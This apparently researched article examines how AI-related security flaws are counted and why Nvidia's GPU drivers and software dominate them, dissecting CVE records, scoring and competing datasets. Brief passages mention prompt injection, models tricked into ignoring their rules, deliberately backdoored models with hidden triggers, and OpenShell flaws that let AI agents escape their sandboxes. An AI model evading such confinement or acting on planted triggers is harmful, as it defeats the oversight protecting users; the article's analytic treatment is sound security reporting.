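# AI vulnerabilities concentrated in a few vendors such as Nvidia, and what this means for supply-chain risk

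## The parts of an AI computing system and how their flaws are recorded

An AI service depends on hardware and software from many suppliers, and a security flaw in any of these parts can expose the organisations that use the service. Such a flaw is called a vulnerability, and an attacker can exploit it to read data, alter it or stop a system from working. In one large dataset of AI-related vulnerabilities from 2018 to 2025, more than half are in the category of graphics processing units (GPUs) and other AI hardware, and most of those are flaws in software from the American company Nvidia.

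What that figure means for Nvidia's customers depends on their supply chains. A computing product's supply chain consists of all the organisations, components and services involved in making, delivering and maintaining it, from the chip designer to the firm that installs the latest update. Vendor concentration is the degree to which users depend on a small number of suppliers. A list of flaws cannot measure this, because the number of flaws recorded for a supplier does not show how many users depend on it.

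### From the application down to the chip

On a server that answers questions with a language model, each question first reaches an application, such as a customer-service assistant. The application passes it to an inference server, a program that loads a trained model and answers requests to it over a network. Developers built the model in a framework such as PyTorch, which uses CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform and libraries, for the heavy arithmetic. All of this usually runs in a container, a packaged program that runs separately from others but shares the host machine's kernel. The GPU driver, through which programs use the GPU, is below the container, followed by the firmware and the chip.

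The kernel is the core of the operating system. It controls memory and devices and keeps programs out of one another's data. Ordinary programs can access only what the kernel permits, but code inside the kernel has no such limits. An attacker who takes over kernel code therefore gains the whole machine, including other users' programs, rather than only what a single application could reach.

| Layer | What it does | Privileges | Who supplies it |
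|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Takes users' requests and presents the answers | An ordinary account, often with passwords to databases and other services | Software companies, in-house teams |
| Model-serving software | Loads the model and runs it for many users | An ordinary account, but open to network traffic and in possession of the model | Nvidia (Triton, TensorRT-LLM), open-source projects such as vLLM |
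| Framework | Provides the building blocks of models | Those of the program that loads it | Open-source projects with backing from large technology companies |
| CUDA libraries | Turn the model's arithmetic into work for the GPU | Those of the program that loads them | Nvidia; AMD has a counterpart for its own chips |
| Container tools | Start containers and connect them to the GPU | Administrator rights on the host during set-up | Open-source projects and companies such as Docker; Nvidia for the GPU connection |
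| GPU driver | Passes work and data between programs and the GPU | Partly inside the kernel | The GPU's vendor |
| Firmware | Starts and controls the hardware | Beneath the operating system, largely out of its sight | Chip vendors, server makers, specialist firms |
| Chip | Does the arithmetic | Direct access to its own memory and to parts of the server's | Designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Google; contract manufacturers such as TSMC |

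The driver is an attractive target because ordinary programs call it constantly and part of it runs in the kernel. Cybersecurity Help's *Missing Authorization in NVIDIA Windows GPU Display Driver* places a May 2026 flaw, CVE-2026-24190, in the driver's "kernel mode layer", where a user with few rights could run code and gain more rights. Cloud companies often divide a server into virtual machines, each with its own operating system, and use Nvidia's vGPU software to share one physical GPU among them. A guest driver runs inside each virtual machine, and a Virtual GPU Manager runs on the host.

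Nvidia sells or gives away products at nearly every level of the table, and its flaws are spread just as widely. *NVIDIA (Merlin) Products January 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026), from the South Korean security company AhnLab, reported flaws in the CUDA Toolkit. In August, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) covered the Triton inference server and two operating systems for network switches. A week later, the agency's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) covered tools for running AI agents, network-management software and a small AI computer. Cybersecurity Help's *Software catalogue for nVidia* lists 120 products, including the management controller of a data-centre server and Megatron-LM, a library for training large models. Any count of "Nvidia flaws" mixes these layers, which have very different privileges.

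### How a flaw becomes a public record

The main public catalogue is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, pays for it, and the non-profit organisation MITRE runs it from day to day. Each entry, or CVE record, has a unique number that begins with a year. The catalogue is growing fast. Starks (2026) reported in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that it had gained more than 67,000 records in 2026 by mid-September, and that AI was adding to the rise.

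A flaw usually enters the catalogue after someone goes looking for it. Nvidia thanks its finders on a public page, and they include independent researchers, university laboratories, security teams at Tencent and Cisco, Nvidia's own Offensive Security Research team, and at least one automated discovery engine. AI is making such searches easy enough to worry the catalogue's managers. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that in August 2026 the board discussed a pilot scheme for "frontier AI" researchers and the problems of duplicate findings and of crediting finders.

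Under Nvidia's *PSIRT Policies* (PSIRT stands for product security incident response team), the finder should report the flaw privately and keep it quiet while Nvidia investigates and prepares a fix. Nvidia then publishes a security bulletin intended to give customers enough detail to protect themselves but too little to help an attacker. A flaw in Nvidia's own product code gets a CVE number if customers have to download a fix. If Nvidia can fix the flaw itself on its cloud service, it publicly thanks the finder but normally doesn't add the flaw to the CVE catalogue.

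Nvidia can issue the number because it is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation permitted to assign CVE numbers and write the records. Many CNAs are vendors. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA with the best-fitting remit, often the vendor of the flawed product, has the right of first refusal. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation decides whether the flaw is real and, if so, tells another CNA to assign the number. If the vendor is not a CNA, MITRE acts as the CNA of last resort and will take a request from the finder if the vendor is unwilling or unreachable.

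The same rules assign one number to each flaw that a vendor can fix independently of any other. Two such flaws in a single product get separate numbers, and ten products that contain the same vulnerable code share one number. A company does not get a new number for updating a flawed library inside its own product.

A record also classifies the flaw with a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of types of mistake. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) converts a set of judgements about the flaw into a severity score from 0 to 10, where 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or above is critical. Nvidia publishes only the "base" score, which ignores the customer's circumstances. Nvidia warns in its policy that its assessment averages risk across many kinds of installed system and may not match the risk to any one of them.

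A flaw's likelihood of being exploited is separate from its severity and has its own measures. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers are known to have used.

NIST, the US standards institute, runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds detail to CVE records. NIST once aimed to analyse all of them but stopped in 2026 because of the volume. Until recently it also routinely gave its own severity score, but it no longer does so where the CNA has supplied one, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. As a result, the vendor's severity rating of its own product will more often be the only official one.

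### One record, field by field

CVE-2026-24187 is a flaw in Nvidia's GPU driver for Linux, the operating system of most AI servers. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026), Nvidia reserved the number on 21 January 2026, while the flaw was still secret, and published the record on 26 May. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) dates Nvidia's bulletin about the flaw to 19 May. The UAE government's Cyber Security Council issued its own warning that day, *Security Updates-NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers and vGPU Software* (2026). The number was therefore in public use without a record for about a week, longer than the 72 hours the CNA rules allow. MITRE calls this state "reserved but public".

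The assigner field reads "nvidia", so Nvidia wrote this account of its own flaw. The discovery source field reads "unknown", although Nvidia's acknowledgements page credits Yegor Vasilenko.

The record next gives the type of weakness, CWE-416, "use after free". A program reserves a piece of memory, stores something there and later frees the space for other uses. In a use-after-free flaw, the program keeps the old address and uses it again, when the space may hold something different. *UAF in NVIDIA Linux Display Driver Enables Privilege Escalation* (stack.watch, 2026) explains that the program may then crash or read unexpected values. An attacker who can choose what fills the space can do more harm, because the program may treat the attacker's data as its own. In kernel code, that can give the attacker control of the machine. The record lists the possible results as denial of service, higher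 privileges, disclosure of information, data tampering and execution of the attacker's code.

The list of affected products has seventeen entries, covering consumer, workstation and data-centre GPUs on driver branches 595, 580 and 535, as well as the vGPU guest driver, the Virtual GPU Manager and the cloud-gaming versions of both. Each entry gives the affected versions, such as those before 580.159.03 on branch 580. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* adds the fixed vGPU releases, which are 20.1, 19.5 and 16.14.

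The record then gives the score, 8.8, and a string of abbreviations for the judgements behind it. The attack is local and not complex, and it requires only low privileges and no action by a victim. It can seriously harm the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. Its "scope" is "changed", which means the damage can spread past the flawed component to other parts of the system.

"Local" means that the attacker must already be able to run something on the machine and cannot attack it directly over the internet. This requirement is a real obstacle on one person's workstation, but every user of a shared server already meets it. OSG (2026), a network that pools computing power for researchers, told its administrators to prioritize multi-user systems and machines that run outsiders' programs.

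CVE-2026-24187 scores 8.8 or 7.8 depending on whether its scope is judged "changed" or "unchanged". CVSS version 3.1 computes an impact value and an exploitability value, which CVELogic's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026) gives as 6.0 and 2.0. If the scope is "changed", the formula multiplies their sum by 1.08. With unrounded values, the result is just over 8.70, which CVSS rounds up to 8.8. Tenable's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026) gives the same CVSS string except that the scope is "unchanged". That removes the multiplier and slightly lowers both values, giving a score of 7.8. CVE-2026-24190, the flaw in the kernel layer, has a different weakness type, CWE-862 ("missing authorization"), but its GCVE entry has the same string as Tenable's.

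CISA added the last block of the record. It reported no known exploitation as of 26 May, judged that the attack is not easily automated, and rated the technical impact of a successful attack as "total".

### Reported flaws, danger and dependants

It is easy to confuse how many of Nvidia's flaws have public records with how dangerous those flaws are or how many organisations depend on Nvidia. These three measures give different results for CVE-2026-24187.

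The flaw counts as one vulnerability, although it has seventeen product entries. The bulletin that announced it covers fifteen vulnerabilities, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026).

How dangerous the flaw appears depends on the measure. Nvidia scores it 8.8, near the top of the "high" band, while Cybersecurity Help rates all fifteen flaws in the bulletin "low". The day after the record appeared, CVELogic showed an EPSS estimate of a 0.01% chance of exploitation within 30 days, though an estimate made so early rests on little evidence. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026) marked the flaw as absent from the KEV catalogue. The 8.8 and the 0.01% are compatible because the score describes what a successful attack could do, while EPSS estimates how likely an attempt is.

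The record has no field for dependants. Even a customer who wants to check for exposure may struggle, because a large and growing share of new records lack a machine-readable identifier for the affected software, as Tom Alrich of the security foundation OWASP told Starks. In this record, the products are named only in words, and CVELogic's page about it lists no affected products.

Companies further along the supply chain also record flaws in Nvidia's software. Amazon repackages Nvidia's kernel modules and CUDA drivers for its own version of Linux, and AWS's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026) dates the repaired packages to 8 June. Dell's *DSA-2026-169* (2026) lists the Nvidia driver in its personal computers as a "third-party component" with several flaws from the same Nvidia bulletin. In a post on Nvidia's developer forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a firm that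 looks after Dell servers for a financial company asked whether a "local" flaw still obliged it to update them when they have no connection to the outside world.

It listed seven sets of machines. Three already had the fix and three did not, according to the version numbers in the CVE record. The seventh ran a driver from branch 575, which is not in the record. Dell's support staff had referred the firm to Nvidia, but the firm had no support contract with Nvidia.

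## What the vulnerability counts show and how they are made

In March 2026, TrendAI, a business of the security company Trend Micro, published *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues. They reported 6,086 AI-related CVE records from 2018 to 2025 and placed 3,127 of these, or 51.4%, in a category called "GPU and AI hardware".

The count of 3,127 must include other companies' flaws, because even the highest public count of Nvidia's is less than two-fifths of that number. It looks like one company's total because the category is described mainly by Nvidia's drivers, CUDA libraries, vGPU software and DGX computers.

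### From 330,239 records to 6,086

Girnus and colleagues began with a database of 330,239 CVE records, which they queried on 28 January 2026. Their yearly totals for 2018 to 2025, the years they studied, add up to 224,808, so the database also covers other years. AI flaws make up about 2.7% of the records from 2018 to 2025.

A keyword filter first selected records containing AI-related terms. This is fast but imprecise, because a word like "GPU" can also appear in records of flaws that affect gaming computers rather than AI servers. A large language model then checked the selected records, assigned them to eight categories and scored its confidence.

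The published method leaves out the keywords, the confidence threshold for including a record, and any error rate from a human check of the model's decisions. Under "verification", the researchers say they drew every figure directly from the database. This prevents copying errors but does not correct records that the model put in the wrong category.

| Category | What it covers | Records | Share of 6,086 | Rated high or critical |
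|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU and AI hardware | Drivers, CUDA libraries, vGPU software, AI computers | 3,127 | 51.4% | 18% |
| Machine-learning frameworks | TensorFlow, PyTorch, MLflow | 1,624 | 26.7% | 32.9% |
| Language-model tools and applications | Langflow, vLLM, Dify | 1,243 | 20.4% | 45.1% |
| AI model security | Systems that serve and validate models | 876 | 14.4% | 40.3% |
| AI data pipelines | Collection and preparation of data | 755 | 12.4% | 27% |
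| Agentic AI | Systems that take actions by themselves | 363 | 6.0% | 40.5% |
| AI supply chain | Package managers, model registries | 114 | 1.9% | 46.5% |
| MCP servers | Programs that connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol | 102 | 1.7% | 38.2% |

A record can belong to several categories, so the category counts add up to 8,204, an average of 1.35 categories per record, and the percentages add up to about 135%. The 51.4% is the share of records in the GPU category, including those that also belong to other categories.

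### A rising count and a falling share

The AI figures in the table below are from Girnus and colleagues. The last column is from stack.watch, which counts the Nvidia flaws listed in the US National Vulnerability Database.

| Year | All CVE records | AI records | AI share | Nvidia records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18,672 | 178 | 0.95% | 7 |
| 2019 | 19,200 | 201 | 1.05% | 16 |
| 2020 | 19,776 | 194 | 0.98% | 35 |
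| 2021 | 22,304 | 539 | 2.42% | 75 |
| 2022 | 26,491 | 569 | 2.15% | 43 |
| 2023 | 29,357 | 692 | 2.36% | 28 |
| 2024 | 40,844 | 1,583 | 3.87% | 34 |
| 2025 | 48,164 | 2,130 | 4.42% | 174 |
| 2026, to 17 November | | | | 418 |

AI-related CVE records nearly tripled in 2021, mostly because Google audited its own framework, TensorFlow. TrendAI's researchers call that spike "artificial", but they infer from the growth in 2025 that AI systems are attracting more attention from attackers. AI records rose by 34.6% that year, compared with 17.9% for all CVE records. These figures can't support the inference, because a flaw gets a CVE record when someone finds and reports it, whether or not attackers are interested in it.

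The researchers give no yearly counts for the GPU category, but their 2026 forecast implies a count for 2025. They expect 1,000 to 1,300 GPU records in 2026, or growth of 10% to 43%. Dividing 1,000 by 1.10, or 1,300 by 1.43, gives about 909 for 2025. The same calculation for language-model tools gives 756, which matches the number the researchers report, so the method appears sound.

The GPU category reportedly grew by 21.6% in 2025, to 909 records, which implies about 748 in 2024. Subtracting both years from the total of 3,127 leaves about 1,470 for 2018 to 2023.

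| Period | GPU records (derived) | All AI records | GPU share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2023 | 1,470 | 2,373 | 62% |
| 2024 | 748 | 1,583 | 47% |
| 2025 | 909 | 2,130 | 43% |

The GPU category gained about 160 records in 2025, but its share fell by more than four percentage points because other categories grew faster. Language-model tools rose from 419 records to 756, and agentic AI from 74 to 263. The 51.4% figure for the GPU category is an average over eight years and overstates its share in either of the last two. The researchers overstate the shift when they write that language-model tools "now dominate", because the GPU category was still the largest in 2025.

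### How much of the category is Nvidia's

stack.watch's figures for 2018 to 2025 add up to 412 Nvidia records, or 13% of TrendAI's 3,127. Other trackers find more. RadicalNotion.AI's *What is the nvidia CNA?* counts 822 records that Nvidia itself issued between 2016 and mid-2026. The same site's *nvidia Vulnerabilities* counts 993 that affect Nvidia's products, going back to 2006. The highest total, from vuln.today, was 1,228 in mid-October 2026.

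Even that total equals only 39% of the category, and it includes hundreds of flaws from 2026, which TrendAI excluded. Unless a great many Nvidia flaws are recorded under other companies' names, most of the category must come from elsewhere. The most likely sources are drivers for other companies' graphics chips and records that the language model should have rejected. The gap is widest in the early years. TrendAI's researchers say that GPU and hardware flaws dominated from 2018 to 2020, but stack.watch has only seven Nvidia records for 2018, when TrendAI counted 178 AI records.

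The trackers' counts differ because each tracker links flaws to companies in its own way. One may count the records that Nvidia issued, and another the records whose product field mentions Nvidia. AKAOMA's *nvidia CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* (2026) found 597 Nvidia records up to January 2026 and 81 in the year to mid-February 2026, less than half of stack.watch's figure for 2025.

It is also unclear how many of the flaws in the GPU category relate to AI. TrendAI includes Nvidia's drivers without separating those for games from those for AI, and separating them would be hard. stack.watch lists 124 flaws for GeForce, Nvidia's line of cards for gamers, and 123 for Tesla, the former brand of its data-centre GPUs. The totals are so close that many of the flaws are probably the same, in driver code that both lines share. CVE-2026-24187, for example, affects both kinds of GPU. Excluding every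 flaw that affects a gaming card would therefore remove many that also affect AI servers.

Some Nvidia flaws have no plausible link to AI. CVE-2019-5665 was in the driver's 3D Vision service, which displayed games and films in stereoscopic 3D. The site stack.watch lists 18 flaws in GeForce Experience, a companion program for gamers. A keyword filter for "Nvidia" or "GPU" would catch all of these, and only the language model's check could exclude them.

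The number of recorded Nvidia vulnerabilities is rising much faster than the number in TrendAI's category. stack.watch lists 34 for Nvidia in 2024, 174 in 2025 and 418 in 2026 up to 17 November, and their average severity score rose from 6.74 in 2025 to 7.33 in 2026. According to the site, some flaws may be tagged under another product or name, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. AKAOMA's count is much lower, but it also more than doubled in a year.

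Much of the recent growth comes from software other than the GPU driver. None of the fifty newest Nvidia flaws on stack.watch's page, dated 13 October to 17 November 2026, is in the driver. Thirteen are in OpenShell, which runs AI agents in sandboxes. Eight are in Slurm, which schedules jobs on shared computing clusters, and eight are in the AIStore storage system. The list covers only five weeks, and Nvidia had issued a driver bulletin in September. But counts of Nvidia's flaws increasingly include software that has little to do with hardware, and TrendAI's hardware category includes many flaws that are not Nvidia's.

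A second TrendAI figure refers to Nvidia alone. It comes from TrendAI's Zero Day Initiative, a bug-bounty programme that rewards researchers for reporting flaws. Girnus and colleagues found 35 AI-related cases in the programme, of which 15, or 43%, affected Nvidia. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, came second with eight. The GPU category also made up about 43% of AI records in 2025, but this is a coincidence, because that figure is a product category's share of more than two thousand CVE records, not a vendor's share of bounty cases.

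Thirty-five cases are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample of all AI flaws, the 95% confidence interval for Nvidia's share would run from about 28% to 59%. The sample isn't random, because researchers choose their targets and the programme influences their choice. In 2025 its hacking contest, Pwn2Own Berlin, included an AI infrastructure category for the first time, with Nvidia's Triton inference server among the targets. The researchers expect such contests to produce a surge of findings in the products they feature.

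Eight of the 35 cases (23%) were critical, compared with 11.1% of the scored records in the main dataset. The confidence interval is about 12% to 39%, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. A programme that pays for serious flaws is likely to receive more of them.

### What the severity figures leave out

According to Girnus and colleagues, only 18% of GPU and AI hardware flaws are high or critical, the lowest share of any category. That figure depends on how the count treats records without a score, so it is uncertain evidence that GPU flaws are numerous but mild.

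Of the 6,086 AI records, 2,829 have no CVSS version 3 score. The researchers count 1,593 high or critical flaws, which is 48.9% of the scored records but 26.2% of all records, though in one passage they mistakenly describe the 26.2% as a share of the scored ones. The category percentages also appear to be based on all records, including those without a score. The published figures of 46.5% for supply-chain records and 38.2% for MCP records match 53 of 114 and 39 of 102, respectively.

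On that reading, about 563 of the 3,127 GPU records have a high or critical score, and the unscored records are counted with the less severe ones. Scoring them could only raise the 18%. If the same proportion of records is scored in the GPU category as in the whole dataset, 53.5%, then about 34% of the scored GPU flaws are high or critical, which is still below the overall 48.9%. But if an unusually large share of GPU records lack scores, the true difference could be small or even reversed.

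The flaws in Nvidia's own records look more serious. *What is the nvidia CNA?* counts 23 critical and 328 high-severity flaws in the 822 records Nvidia issued. That is 43%, even though about a third of the records have no score. The records cover a slightly different period from TrendAI's, but the gap between 43% and 18% is too large for the 18% to describe Nvidia's flaws.

Missing scores can distort an average even more. AKAOMA gives Nvidia's flaws an average score of 3.17, while *nvidia Vulnerabilities* gives 7.1. AKAOMA shows a score of 0 for many recent flaws, including several that could let an attacker run code, so it apparently counts missing scores as zeros.

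The scores that do exist depend on who assigned them. *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for NVIDIA Corporation as of 07/17/2026* (NIST, 2026) compares Nvidia's judgements with those of NIST's analysts. For CVE-2025-33255, Nvidia judged that an attacker would need local access, high privileges and a complex attack. NIST's analyst assumed a simple attack over the network with no privileges, partly because the public description gave too little information to rule that out. Under the CVSS formula, Nvidia's judgements give a score of 7.5 ("high") and NIST's give 9.8 ("critical"). TrendAI does not say whose scores it used.

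The data on types of weakness are even sparser, as only 664 of the 6,086 records (11%) include one. The most common is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page that other people open, with 62 records. Code injection is second with 45. Girnus and colleagues say that GPU flaws are mostly memory errors, such as use-after-free flaws and out-of-bounds writes, in which a program writes beyond the space reserved for it. Neither type is in the top ten, where the lowest entry has 19 records. GPU flaws make up more than half of the dataset but must be scarce among the 664, so the ranking mainly describes web-facing AI software.

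### The dispute over what counts as an AI vulnerability

Other counts for the same years are far lower than TrendAI's. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) counted flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations listed in the National Vulnerability Database. It found four for 2024, all prompt injections, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions given to a model. It found thirteen for 2025 up to the time of the search.

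Fluency Security wrote its article partly to rebut Wallarm, a firm that protects programming interfaces (APIs) and had reported more than 400 AI vulnerabilities for 2024. Fluency argued that Wallarm, in line with its marketing, had counted almost any flaw connected with an API. Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat* took an approach between the two, searching for 24 keywords such as "PyTorch", "ChatGPT" and "prompt injection".

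| Source | What counts as an AI flaw | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency Security | Flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations | 4 | 13 (part of the year) |
| Cisco Talos | Records with any of 24 AI keywords | 168 | 330 |
| Wallarm | A broad definition that takes in many API flaws | over 400 | |
| Girnus and colleagues | Eight categories, from GPU drivers to AI agents | 1,583 | 2,130 |

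The highest count for 2024 is almost 400 times the lowest. GPU flaws explain only part of the difference. Without them, TrendAI would still have about 835 records for that year, five times Cisco Talos's count.

The definition also determines how important GPU makers appear. None of Cisco Talos' keywords refers to GPUs, CUDA or Nvidia, so its count would include a driver flaw only by chance. TrendAI's definition places such flaws in the largest category. Fluency Security attributes three of its thirteen entries for 2025 to Nvidia, and all three are in container tools or data-science libraries.

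A narrow definition can still be careless. Fluency Security's list includes a flaw in ASUS AI Suite 3, a program for adjusting a computer's motherboard settings, apparently because the program has "AI" in its name.

The Russian security company Kaspersky counts flaws in language models, AI tools and plugins. Its *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* (2026) reported 935 for the second quarter of 2026, ten times as many as in the last quarter of 2025. That implies about 94 for the earlier quarter, whereas TrendAI's total for 2025 averages more than 530 a quarter. Kaspersky uses GitHub's advisories and a Russian state database as well as the CVE catalogue.

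The increase Kaspersky reported is large under any definition, but a few projects may account for much of it. Kaspersky's *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026* (2026) notes that OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, had more than 200 CVE records in that quarter. If all of them are among the 935, OpenClaw alone accounts for over a fifth of the total. According to EngineerIT (2026), which reprinted the company's announcement, 119 of the flaws were critical, almost five times as many as at the end of 2025. Since the total grew tenfold, the critical share must have fallen from about a quarter to an eighth.

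People also disagree about whether weaknesses in AI models themselves should get CVE numbers. Attackers can trick a model into ignoring its rules, extract private data that it memorised in training, or copy it by asking it enough questions. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that these weaknesses normally should not. The company proposes assigning a CVE number only if the model failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and the problem is particular to that model, so that the number would help users find and fix it.

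Nvidia says that almost no attack on a model passes both. A model that responds to a malicious prompt is still doing its ordinary calculation, and any model open to unlimited questions is exposed to the same kinds of attack. The company compares this to a website that passes a visitor's text straight to its database. An attacker can extract data this way, but the database is working as designed and the mistake is in the website. By the same logic, if opening a model file runs malicious code, the fault is in the framework that opened it or in the file format.

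Nvidia allows one exception, for a model that someone has deliberately corrupted during training so that a hidden trigger changes its behaviour. Such a model is a specific file that users could look up and remove.

The argument against assigning CVE numbers is strongest for attacks that work on every model, where users would learn nothing new from one. It is weaker for a fault in one version of a model that the developer could remove by retraining. Users of that version would benefit from a shared identifier, as users of a faulty driver do.

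Nvidia's rule also affects which suppliers appear in the counts. A company that distributes drivers and frameworks for customers to install will accumulate CVE records, while one that only offers access to a model over the internet may have very few. Weaknesses in the model do not qualify for a record, and if the company follows the same policy as Nvidia, most flaws that it can fix on its own servers do not qualify either.

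## Why GPU vendors report so many flaws

A vendor can have many public flaws because its code is poor, because it has a lot of code, or because many people examine the code and the vendor publishes what they find. The number of CVE records is roughly the product of five factors:

*records = exposed code × flaws per unit of code × share of flaws found × share of those published × records per published flaw*

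Exposed code is code an attacker can reach, such as driver functions that any program may call. The share of flaws found depends on how hard people search. Outsiders see only the vulnerability records, so they have to use indirect evidence to estimate factors such as how much code is exposed and what share of its flaws has been found.

The total number of records can be misleading because a vendor with fewer flaws can have more records. Suppose two vendors each expose a million lines of code. The first has 200 flaws. Researchers find 5% of them in a year and the vendor publishes half of those, which makes five records. The second has 100 flaws, but researchers find 40% of them in a year and the vendor publishes all of those, which makes 40 records, eight times as many as the first.

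The factors also influence one another. For example, a prize for finding flaws attracts searchers and gives them a reason to want their findings published. The formula still helps explain sudden changes, because some factors, such as the size of a driver, can't change quickly. The effort people put into searching a driver can grow sevenfold in one summer, much faster than the driver itself.

### One large driver for games and data centres

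A GPU driver manages the GPU much as an operating system manages the main processor. It allocates memory, schedules work and keeps users' data separate, and it also runs displays and decodes video. The security company LevelBlue notes that low-privilege programs routinely send complex data structures to the kernel part of Nvidia's Windows driver. The driver must check those structures, and a missed check can create a vulnerability.

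AI work relies on some of the most intricate parts of this code. One of the flaws Nvidia announced in May 2026 was in UVM (unified virtual memory), which lets the main processor and the GPU use the same memory addresses. NVD's *CVE-2026-24195* (2026) attributes the flaw to improper validation of user input.

Gaming, workstation and data-centre cards share driver branches, so a flaw in a feature meant for one group of customers can also be present on another group's machines. In October 2025, for example, Nvidia fixed a flaw in a video decoder in both its Windows and Linux drivers. But not every flaw affects every machine. Dell listed only five of the May flaws, about a third of the total, for its personal computers.

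Supporting old hardware adds to the code Nvidia has to maintain. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) advised owners of GTX 700, 900 and 1000 cards to install the September 2026 fixes. Nvidia no longer tunes its drivers for new games on the GTX 750 to GTX 10 series, but it plans to supply security updates through 2028, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA releases new security driver for GTX 750 through GTX 10-series GPUs* (2026). The GTX 750 went on sale in 2014. A flaw fixed in several driver branches still counts only once, because the CVE rules give it a single number.

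Nvidia writes most of its driver in C and C++, languages that leave the programmer to ensure that each memory access is valid. All six flaws listed in Nvidia's October 2025 driver bulletin were errors of this kind. Three were null pointer dereferences, in which a program follows an address that points to nothing and usually crashes. The others were an uninitialised pointer, a read outside the permitted memory and a double free, in which the program releases the same memory twice.

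Other companies' GPU drivers have similar flaws. Arghire's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* reports a null pointer dereference in AMD's Linux GPU driver and nine flaws in Arm's Mali GPUs, including some that could give access to memory the driver had already freed. Large C programs with kernel privileges tend to have such errors whoever makes the chip, so finding them in Nvidia's drivers doesn't show that Nvidia's programmers are worse than others.

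### Storage, server management and AI agents

Between August and November 2026, Nvidia issued bulletins covering 37 flaws in the products below, none of which is a GPU driver.

| Product | Purpose | Bulletin | Flaws | Most serious problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell and NemoClaw | Running AI agents in sandboxes | 25 August | 18 | Escape from the sandbox (9.9) |
| Infrastructure Controller | Setting up and managing physical servers | 22 September | 14 | Hard-coded credentials (9.8) |
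| NeMo Agent Toolkit | Building AI agents | 27 October | 2 | Missing authentication (10.0) |
| AIStore | Storing large amounts of training data | 24 November | 3 | Access to management functions without logging in |

A sandbox is meant to confine an AI agent that behaves badly or falls under an attacker's control. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) describes two OpenShell flaws with severity scores of 9.9. One allowed an escape from the sandbox. In the other, the interface that creates sandboxes failed to block forbidden inputs. A less severe flaw let an attacker bypass the rules on which network services an agent may use.

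According to Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026), the Infrastructure Controller's code contained fixed login credentials, an older kind of mistake. Anyone who extracts such credentials from one copy of a program may be able to use them on other installations. The product also lacked authentication for an important function and was open to SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command.

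Security NEXT's *NVIDIAのAIエージェント開発支援ツールに深刻な脆弱性* (2026) reported both of those mistakes in the NeMo Agent Toolkit too. The toolkit's missing authentication received the maximum score of 10.0. Attackers could also place files outside AIStore's intended storage area without logging in, according to Security NEXT's *AI向けストレージ基盤「NVIDIA AIStore」に複数の脆弱性* (2026).

These products increase Nvidia's count through the "exposed code" factor. A company that sold only chips and drivers would have none of these 37 records. Many are also easier to reach than a typical driver flaw, because the software accepts requests over a network. This helps explain why products with comparatively few flaws have so many of the highest scores.

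### What memory-safe languages have changed

Nvidia has tried to reduce flaws per unit of code by changing the programming languages it uses. In 2018 it began to test SPARK, a form of the Ada language designed for mathematical proof. Programmers use a SPARK tool to try to prove that no input can cause certain errors, such as writing beyond the end of an array, and that a function does what they have specified. This method, called formal verification, covers every possible input, while testing covers only a sample.

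Nvidia adopted SPARK for some of its security-critical firmware, which is relatively small and must be trustworthy because the rest of the system relies on it. The kernel part of the GPU driver is still mostly C. Converting it would be a huge task, and proofs become harder as programs grow and share more data.

On Linux, developers at Red Hat are writing a partial replacement with help from Nvidia engineers. The new driver, called Nova, is written in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors unless the programmer explicitly turns off its checks. The first part entered the Linux kernel in 2025, but it was only a foundation, and AI servers continued to use Nvidia's existing driver.

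The public records show no clear effect from using SPARK so far. Security NEXT reported that some of the September 2026 flaws were in firmware, but did not say whether the affected code was in SPARK or C. Memory errors also remained common in the driver. An improvement in a small part of the code would be hard to see in the total number of flaws, especially while people are searching the rest much harder.

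Safer languages would not have prevented most of the flaws in Nvidia's newer products either. AIStore is written in Go, and NeMo Agent Toolkit mostly in Python. Both languages prevent most memory errors, but they don't stop a programmer from leaving out a password check.

### Who is searching, and for what reward

Security researchers have good reasons to focus on Nvidia. TweakTown's *NVIDIA confirms eight high-risk vulnerabilities in GeForce drivers, urges everyone updates* reports that hundreds of millions of Nvidia GPUs are in use, so a driver flaw matters to many people. Testing is also cheap because gaming and data-centre cards share much of their driver code, so a researcher can look for flaws in an AI server's driver with an ordinary gaming card.

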